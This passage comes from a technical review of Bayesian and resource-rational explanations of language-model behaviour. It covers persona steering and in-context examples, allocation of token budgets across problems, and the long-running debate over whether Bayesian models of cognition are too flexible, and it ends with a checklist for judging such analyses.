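| 0 | 0.2% | 12% |
| 16 | 12% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 98% |

Sixteen examples or steering of strength 2 would each leave the persona unlikely, but together they make it very likely. The two influences simply add up in log-odds, and the abrupt change comes from converting log-odds to probabilities. The persona becomes more likely than not when the number of examples passes

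N* = [−(a × m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

which is 36 examples without steering and 4 with steering of strength 2. Steering in the opposite direction, with m = −1, raises it to 64. A test with only a few examples could therefore miss a change that a slightly longer prompt would produce.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted a, b, γ and α to the average behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with prompts of up to 128 examples. They tested the fit on steering strengths they had left out. Predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas, and predicted and measured values of N* had a correlation of 0.97. They found similar results for personas the model adopts more readily, such as one with an interest in science, and for a task that required the model to learn new meanings for the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

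The additive pattern is the best evidence for the account, since examples and steering could have interacted in many other ways. The evidence that steering specifically changes the prior is weaker, because steering that acted like a fixed piece of extra evidence would produce the same shift in log-odds. The held-out tests also used personas already in the fit, so the equation cannot predict how many examples a new persona will need until someone has measured that persona's parameters.

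The equation holds only for moderate steering, because beyond a certain strength the probability no longer changes steadily. Steering usually worked at only one layer or a few, and it had no clear effect on some other models, including Microsoft's phi-4-mini, perhaps because they represent these concepts differently or the method failed to find the right direction. Vectors calculated from prompts with several examples worked worse than vectors of equal size from single questions, contrary to what Bigelow and colleagues expected.

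### Adding the cost of computation

The models above assume that a network has limits, such as an imprecise count or a discount on evidence, but they don't address how it should best use its limited capacity. *A Rational Analysis of Few-Shot Learning in Transformers* (Wurgaft, 2026) describes the aim of work on that question as explaining behaviour by optimal adaptation to data "given computational constraints".

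Lieder and Griffiths (2020) developed this idea for human psychology in *Resource-rational analysis*. They object to Anderson's advice to assume little about computational limits, because people's limits are often severe and many of the problems people face would take an impossible amount of calculation to solve exactly. Ordinary rational analysis therefore cannot explain errors that come from limited time or memory.

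They took a better standard, bounded optimality, from AI research. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would perform better. Some program always meets this standard, but it may be that no real machine can match the ideal of unlimited computation.

The analyst subtracts a penalty for thinking from its expected benefit. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering correctly without checking, and one, two or three checks raise this to 85%, 92% and 95%. If a right answer earns 100 points and each check loses 5 points, the expected totals for zero to three checks are 70, 80, 82 and 80. The best policy is to check twice and accept an 8% chance of error. Anderson's rule for when to stop searching memory follows the same logic.

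Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, asked whether language models economize on computation in this way even if nobody trained them to use less of it. Their problems list several variables that can be on or off, and the results of a few trials. The model must find which two variables determine the outcome, and the prompt states the rule that connects them, such as AND. A solver can check one pair at a time against every trial, or go through the trials one at a time and eliminate the pairs that don't fit. Checking one pair at a time needs little memory, but the number of pairs grows from 3 with three variables to 120 with sixteen.

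The study covered 3,000 problems and two families of models, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each with a reasoning version and an ordinary instruction-trained one. The models mostly checked pairs when there were few variables and shifted towards elimination as the number grew. The shift was weaker for XOR rules, where the outcome is positive if exactly one of the two variables is on, and for their opposite, XNOR. The Qwen models hardly used elimination for these rules.

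Hu and colleagues interpret this as a sensible way to save effort. Suppose there are eight variables and four are on during a trial with a positive outcome. Under AND, both of the correct variables must be on, so the trial rules out the four that are off and leaves 6 of the 28 possible pairs. Under XOR, exactly one of the correct variables must be on, so the trial leaves 16 pairs and rules out no variable.

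This explanation depends on how hard it is to keep track of the pairs, because XOR trials are no less informative than AND trials. If all 28 pairs are equally likely, an XOR trial like this one rules out 13.7 pairs on average across positive and negative outcomes, and an AND trial rules out 9.4. The researchers did not measure how hard it is to remember the pairs, so they could not calculate the best strategy and compare the models with it.

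The measurements are also rough. Another language model classified the strategies, and it agreed with human labels on 86 of 100 examples. The best statistical model of strategy choice used the number of pairs and the number of trials, but its pseudo-R² was only 0.16, so it left most of the variation unexplained.

The results on effort are clearer. The models' responses grew steadily longer as the number of variables and trials increased, and they were longer for XOR and XNOR problems. The DeepSeek reasoning model stayed almost perfect on every rule. The ordinary version got worse on XOR and XNOR as variables were added, and when the researchers allowed it only a direct answer, its accuracy collapsed almost immediately. The models therefore wrote more when a problem needed more work, but that doesn't show that they stopped when further reasoning was no longer worth the effort.

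### Dividing effort between problems

Stopping at the right point matters more when several problems share one budget. Suppose a model has 6,000 tokens for two problems. It has a 50% chance of solving the first with 1,000 tokens and a 60% chance with 5,000. For the second, the chances are 10% and 80%. Spending 1,000 tokens on the first problem and 5,000 on the second gives an average of 1.3 right answers, while the reverse split gives 0.7.

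*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests six models from 2026 on sets of six problems with a shared budget. The problems come from mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. Each set has three problems that usually take short answers, two that take medium-length answers and one that takes a long answer, in random order. The budget is either 20% or 80% of what the model used on such sets without a limit. In one version, models answer in writing and the budget counts tokens. In the other, they use a computer and the budget counts actions.

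The researchers also ran each model on each problem separately, five times at each of several budgets. From these results they calculated the best way to divide the shared budget. This division did better than the model's own in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and version, and tied in the other. In the written version, its average score was 1.16 problems higher out of six. Having six problems in the prompt explained little of the gap. When two of the models were given all six but had to solve only one, their accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

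The gap overstates how badly the models divided their effort. The ideal division uses success rates that a model could not know in advance. It also benefits from lucky runs, because it picks the best budget for each problem from only five attempts at each level. A tight budget could also leave almost nothing to divide. For GPT-5.5, a sixth of the smaller budget was 38 tokens in mathematics and 6 in abstract reasoning.

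Other comparisons do not require knowing the problems in advance. In the written version with the larger budget, splitting the budget equally among the problems did better than the model's own division for at least three of the six models. This comparison favours the equal split because it counts a problem as solved if any solo attempt succeeded within that share. At both budgets, models were less accurate on the last problem than on the first, even though the order was random. With the smaller budget, the first problem took between 21% and 53% of the output that the researchers could assign to a problem.

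Five of the six models did substantial work on more than half of the problems, but only DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored above 50% on a measure of whether models changed strategy sensibly in response to new evidence and the remaining budget. In the version with a computer, GPT-5.5 and Tencent's Hy-3 never substantially changed strategy after seeing new results.

In the computer version with the smaller budget, most models missed problems they could have solved mainly because they had used too much of the budget on others. With the larger budget, the most common reason four models missed such problems was that they stopped after partial progress. A general measure of ability based on more than 50 benchmarks did not predict which models would divide their effort well.

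Wang and colleagues then tested two simple rules on three of the models, using the computer version and the smaller budget. One rule made the model take a first step on every problem before a second step on any. The other added a limit on repeated checks of an answer that had not changed. In programming, both rules helped all three models, and the first raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average from 2.60 to 4.10 problems solved out of six. These were actual runs without the advance knowledge used in the ideal division, so they are better evidence that the models had been wasting effort.

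The same rules sometimes hurt performance in the other subjects. In abstract reasoning, the first rule lowered Hy-3's average from 1.22 to 0.48. The researchers suggest that a quick first attempt at a programming problem is informative because the model can run tests on it, while a quick attempt in mathematics or abstract reasoning uses up the budget without showing where more work would help.

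## When a Bayesian explanation is more than a good fit

Bayesian models can match a network's behaviour very closely. Bigelow and colleagues' equation for examples and steering had an average correlation of 0.98 with the probabilities they measured. Such a match explains less if the same kind of model could have matched quite different behaviour just as well. Psychologists debated this problem in Bayesian models of the human mind well before anyone applied the method to language models.

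### Calling any behaviour optimal

Suppose someone draws a coin from a box, tosses it once and gets heads. A network then gives a probability of 0.8 that the coin is heads-heavy. Two analysts who know nothing about the network's training each build a Bayesian model of this answer. Analyst A assumes that half the coins are heads-heavy, and that these land heads 80% of the time and the others 20%. Analyst B assumes that two thirds of the coins are heads-heavy, and that these land heads two thirds of the time and the others one third.

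| Probability that the coin is heads-heavy | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any toss | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| After one head | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After one tail | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| After two heads | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Both models give exactly 0.8 after one head. In A's model the toss multiplies odds of 1 to 1 by 4, and in B's it multiplies odds of 2 to 1 by 2. For any other prior, some likelihood ratio also leads to odds of 4 to 1. The analysts could have found assumptions to match an answer of 0.1 or 0.99 too, so the network's answer of 0.8 is no evidence that it reasons well.

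Freely choosing how much to penalize each mistake can likewise make a decision look optimal. Suppose the network has to name the kind of coin and says "tails-heavy", although it assigns a probability of 0.8 to heads-heavy. That answer is optimal if the penalty for wrongly saying "heads-heavy" is more than four times the penalty for wrongly saying "tails-heavy".

More answers can distinguish the two analysts, because their models differ after a tail. Some pairs of assumptions are harder to tell apart. Suppose an observer estimates a length from a noisy reading, starting from a bell-shaped prior. If the prior has standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation n, the best estimate lies a fraction s²/(s² + n²) of the way from the prior's mean to the reading. The fraction is 0.8 for an observer with s = 2 and n = 1 and for one with s = 4 and n = 2, so if their priors have the same mean,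 they give the same estimate for every reading. Averaging several readings divides both noise variances by the same number, so the two fractions stay equal.

*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) reports this problem for a method that infers the parameters of a Bayesian model from behaviour. The method could reproduce the behaviour as long as it had the right ratio of prior uncertainty to sensory noise.

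An experimenter can tell the two observers apart by asking for their uncertainty as well as their best estimates, since the first observer's posterior has a standard deviation of 0.89 and the second's has a standard deviation of 1.79. The experimenter can also add noise of a known size. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 lowers the first observer's fraction to 0.44 and the second's to 0.67.

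According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), it is easier to single out one explanation of a network when the explanation has to answer more questions, and harder when the analyst allows more candidates. An analyst who leaves the prior, likelihood and cost function all free allows a great many candidates.

### The argument over human cognition

In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Jones and Love criticized theories of the mind that start from the task and the environment and pay little attention to mechanisms. Several leading Bayesian modellers replied that nobody held the "fundamentalist" view.

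Bowers and Davis (2012) argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that researchers often choose priors, likelihoods and loss functions after seeing the data, and would have called the opposite result optimal too. One of their examples is an illusion in which objects seem to move more slowly at low contrast. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) explained it with a prior that favours slow speeds, which has more influence when the visual evidence is poor, but acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for this prior. Later experiments found that fast objects often seem faster at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli replied that the model could fit such results with a prior that rises at high speeds.

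Another example concerns assumptions about what people want. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball goes, yet they usually jump early. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie proposed in 2009 that jumping early is optimal if goalkeepers also want to avoid the feeling of conceding a goal while standing still. Bowers and Davis find this plausible, but they point out that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too, by assuming that goalkeepers only want to save penalties.

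Bowers and Davis also complained that researchers rarely compare Bayesian models with simpler rivals. Any mechanism that is reasonably good at a task will behave somewhat like the ideal one, so a rough match with the ideal is weak evidence for a Bayesian theory.

Probability matching has both Bayesian explanations and a simple non-Bayesian rival. Suppose exactly one of two levers pays out in every round, the left one 70% of the time. Always choosing the left lever wins 70% of rounds. People tend to choose it about 70% of the time instead, which wins only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Some researchers have called this near-optimal for a person who expects to find a pattern. Others suggest that people draw a single sample from their posterior, which is sensible when mistakes do little harm and thinking takes a lot of effort. Bowers and Davis prefer a simple network that repeats a choice until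 it fails and then switches. Here, that rule always picks the lever that paid out last, so it chooses the left one 70% of the time without any prior or likelihood.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that Bayesian modellers use optimality as a tool for explanation and seldom set out to show that people are optimal. Because the problem fully determines the optimal solution, a Bayesian model's claims are about the problem people are solving. Experiments can test those claims and show that a particular model is wrong, although they cannot show that the Bayesian framework as a whole is wrong. Griffiths and colleagues say the same of the germ theory of disease, and scientists judge a framework by whether it keeps producing successful new predictions.

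They also denied that flexibility is a problem only for Bayesian models. Someone who models the mind with a neural network chooses its design, learning algorithm, starting weights and training set, while a Bayesian at least has to write the assumptions down. They gave examples of good practice too. Griffiths and Tenenbaum, studying how people predict life spans and film grosses, collected the real distributions and derived the model's predictions directly from them. A study of visual search compared its Bayesian models with seven non-Bayesian ones.

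Bowers and Davis replied in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012) that they had never claimed Bayesian models have more free parameters than others. They agreed that the framework should be judged by whether it is productive. But they maintained that a model's success is weak evidence for its prior and likelihood, because a different prior and likelihood might work equally well. They would be persuaded by a prediction that current non-Bayesian models miss. By this point the two sides wanted much the same evidence and mainly disagreed about how often Bayesian researchers had supplied it.

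*How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* uses case studies to identify a further problem in how researchers select tasks and models. If they report mostly the tasks on which people look optimal, each report can be accurate while the overall impression is wrong. Research on small networks is open to a similar bias, because researchers favour problems whose ideal forecasts they can calculate, such as coin flips, urn draws, Markov chains and linear regression.

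Tauber and colleagues (2017) keep the Bayesian models but drop the claim of optimality, so the researcher estimates the prior and likelihood from a person's behaviour. This avoids the criticism that Bayesian models call everything optimal, but it no longer explains why the behaviour makes sense. The estimated prior must still predict behaviour that the researcher did not use to estimate it. The priors that Cheng and colleagues inferred for language models are descriptive in the same way.

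### What changes when the subject is a network

A researcher can test whether a network's training data cause a preference by changing the data, as Panwar and colleagues did when they reversed a preference for low frequencies. By contrast, nobody can raise a child in a world of fast objects to see whether the speed illusion reverses. With a network, the analyst can also use the training data in place of a guess about the prior.

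Researchers likewise know the loss a network was trained on, so they don't have to guess at its costs as theorists did with a goalkeeper, which left them free to reinterpret what he wants. Researchers can also retrain the same design from new random weights to check that a result wasn't an accident of one run, and they can alter a network's internal activity directly.

These advantages establish what the ideal predictor is but not why a network departs from it, so researchers can again adjust their explanations of the departures to fit the data. For example, Wurgaft and colleagues' formula needs new parameter values to match the threshold that Gibson and colleagues moved, much as the model of the speed illusion needed a new prior.

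Fit alone is also a poor goal when explaining a network, because a copy of the network would predict its behaviour perfectly and explain nothing. Griffiths and colleagues similarly argued that, for people, a correct account of the mechanism should fit better than a correct account of the problem being solved, since it also captures the errors that the mechanism causes. A Bayesian model therefore doesn't need the best fit, but it should fit better than other accounts of the problem.

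Flexible models can still show how much a Bayesian model leaves out. Lake describes a method that first trains a network to imitate a Bayesian model and then continues training it on human behaviour. If the second step greatly improves the network's predictions, the behaviour has regularities that the Bayesian model missed.

Most of the advantages disappear for commercial language models. Companies keep the training text and weights private, and outsiders cannot retrain the model on different text. The loss is also less clear, because companies train their models further to follow instructions and to reason, using objectives other than predicting the next token. When the weights are public but the training data are not, researchers can intervene on the model's activity but still have to guess at its prior.

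An outside researcher still controls the prompt and can ask a model the same question thousands of times without it remembering earlier attempts, which a psychologist cannot do with a person. The researcher can also estimate a prior from public sources, as McCoy and colleagues did using how often numbers appear in text. Their account also predicted particular wrong answers, which is a stricter test than predicting lower accuracy, but the account becomes more flexible if the prior can vary with the topic of the prompt.

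### Behaving like Bayes' rule and computing it

Bowers and Davis distinguish methodological Bayesians, who use the ideal solution as a benchmark and make no claim about how the mind works, from theoretical Bayesians, who hold that the mind carries out or approximates Bayesian computations. An algorithm that does this has to store priors as probability distributions, estimate likelihoods from incoming data, and multiply the two for at least some of the alternative hypotheses.

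Griffiths and colleagues suspected that nobody was a theoretical Bayesian by this definition. Exact inference requires too much calculation for most realistic problems. People have about 1,000 kinds of smell receptor, for instance, and inferring exactly which odours caused an arbitrary pattern of responses would be infeasible. The mind must therefore use approximations, which need not resemble Bayes' rule. One approximation stores past examples and responds according to how similar they are to the present case. The stored examples act as a prior and the similarity as a likelihood, but both terms appear only in the proof that the method works.

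Psychologists once took people's ability to combine ideas and learn quickly as evidence that the mind manipulates explicit symbols. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that networks without built-in symbols now show similar abilities. Behaviour consistent with Bayes' rule could likewise come from a mechanism that applies the rule to explicit hypotheses, or from something more like a neural network that approximates the answer very well. In either case, the Bayesian account would explain why the behaviour takes the form it does. They leave open how far two systems that behave alike must also work alike.

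Some of the networks described in this report meet Bowers and Davis's definition, and others do not. When Gemma 4 31B worked out the protein problem in writing, its steps met all four conditions. A network that only tracks the number of heads minus tails meets none of them, although its forecasts are ideal. In the one-layer transformers that Piotrowski and colleagues studied, attention added up separate contributions from each token, whereas Bayes' rule would multiply, and the next layer corrected most of the difference.

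The definition is not clear-cut, because multiplying the odds by 4 for each head is equivalent to adding a fixed amount to the log-odds. One could therefore describe the counting network as applying Bayes' rule in another notation. The practical difference appears when a researcher intervenes on the network. If the network stores its prior separately, changing the stored value should shift its forecasts for every sequence as Bayes' rule requires. If training has built the prior into a fixed function from count to forecast, there is no separate value to change.

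*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) explains that such experiments are necessary because interventions can identify what observation cannot, and because networks with the same training can implement different algorithms. It treats the difficulty of establishing a claim about a mechanism as the distance to the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. The smaller that distance, the more experiments a researcher has to plan.

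A reader can seldom tell from the word "Bayesian" which claim a researcher is making. In 2026, researchers collected 6,941 statements from 211 cognitive science articles and had three language models score how far each statement treated Bayesian models as the mind's actual mechanism or as useful tools. The language models' agreement with an expert on a sample of statements was moderate to high. About 76% of the articles leaned towards tools, 18% leaned towards mechanism, and the rest were mixed. Only about a third of the variation in the mechanism scores lay between articles, so the same article often contained both kinds of statement. Articles about perception and movement leaned more towards mechanism than those about higher cognition.

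The word "Bayesian" is also ambiguous in research on neural networks. It can mean that a network's forecasts match a posterior predictive, that they are exchangeable, or that training weighs hypotheses by their evidence. The dispute over whether Raventós and colleagues' networks were "non-Bayesian" depended partly on which meaning was intended.

### A checklist

These points give a reader five things to look for in a finished analysis.

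1. **Prior fixed in advance.** The prior should come from the program that generated the training data, or from a measurement such as word counts. A prior estimated from the behaviour can only summarize that behaviour until it predicts something else.
2. **Rival predictors scored.** The researchers should test a simple rule and a less informed Bayesian predictor on the same data. If either does as well as the full model, the data do not support the full model in particular.
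3. **Few free parameters.** A reader should compare the number of fitted values with the number of separate results they explain, and count the versions of the model that the researchers tried.
4. **Tests on new conditions.** The model should predict new results without refitting, preferably where its rivals disagree. In the coin example, one tail separates the analysts by 0.3 and a second head by only 0.05.
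5. **A stated level of explanation.** He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) suggest that every study of a network say which of Marr's levels it addresses. That a model completes sentences grammatically is a claim about the computational level. That it first finds the subject and then picks a matching verb concerns the algorithm, and that certain units encode the subject's number concerns the implementation.

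Feder and Urbanke's comparison of transformers with exact predictors does well on this list. Zhu and Griffiths's account of incoherent probability judgments does much worse. In that account, a model imagines cases and combines the count with a prior centred on 0.5.

| Check | Transformers and exact predictors | Incoherent probability judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Prior fixed in advance | Yes, by the program that generated the data | Only its centre; its strength is free |
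| Rival predictors scored | Yes, including a simpler Bayesian predictor that did as well as the small networks | Yes, but the answers did not clearly favour either theory |
| Few free parameters | None fitted to the networks | Two: the number of imagined cases and the strength of the prior |
| Tests on new conditions | Yes, including changed sources, and one network failed | The sums were of a kind already familiar from people |
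| Stated level | Forecasts support a computational claim; how attention gathers counts is a separate question | The account describes a procedure, but the evidence is the models' answers |

Average judgments can't identify the two parameters in the probability account, just as average answers couldn't distinguish the two observers of the noisy length. With eight imagined cases and a prior strength of 1, an underlying probability θ produces an average judgment of 0.8θ + 0.1. Sixteen cases and a strength of 2 produce the same average. The spread of repeated answers could distinguish these two combinations. For an underlying probability of 0.5, the judgments would have a standard deviation of 0.14 with eight cases and 0.10 with sixteen.

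Feder and Urbanke's study is credible largely because its Bayesian explanation could fail, and in one case did. They fixed the ideal predictor beforehand, so nobody could adjust its prior to fit the results. A network trained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 then forecast a coin with a bias of 0.4 better than the ideal predictor did. An analyst who had fitted the prior to the network's forecasts could have added a coin near 0.4 to it and reported another good match.
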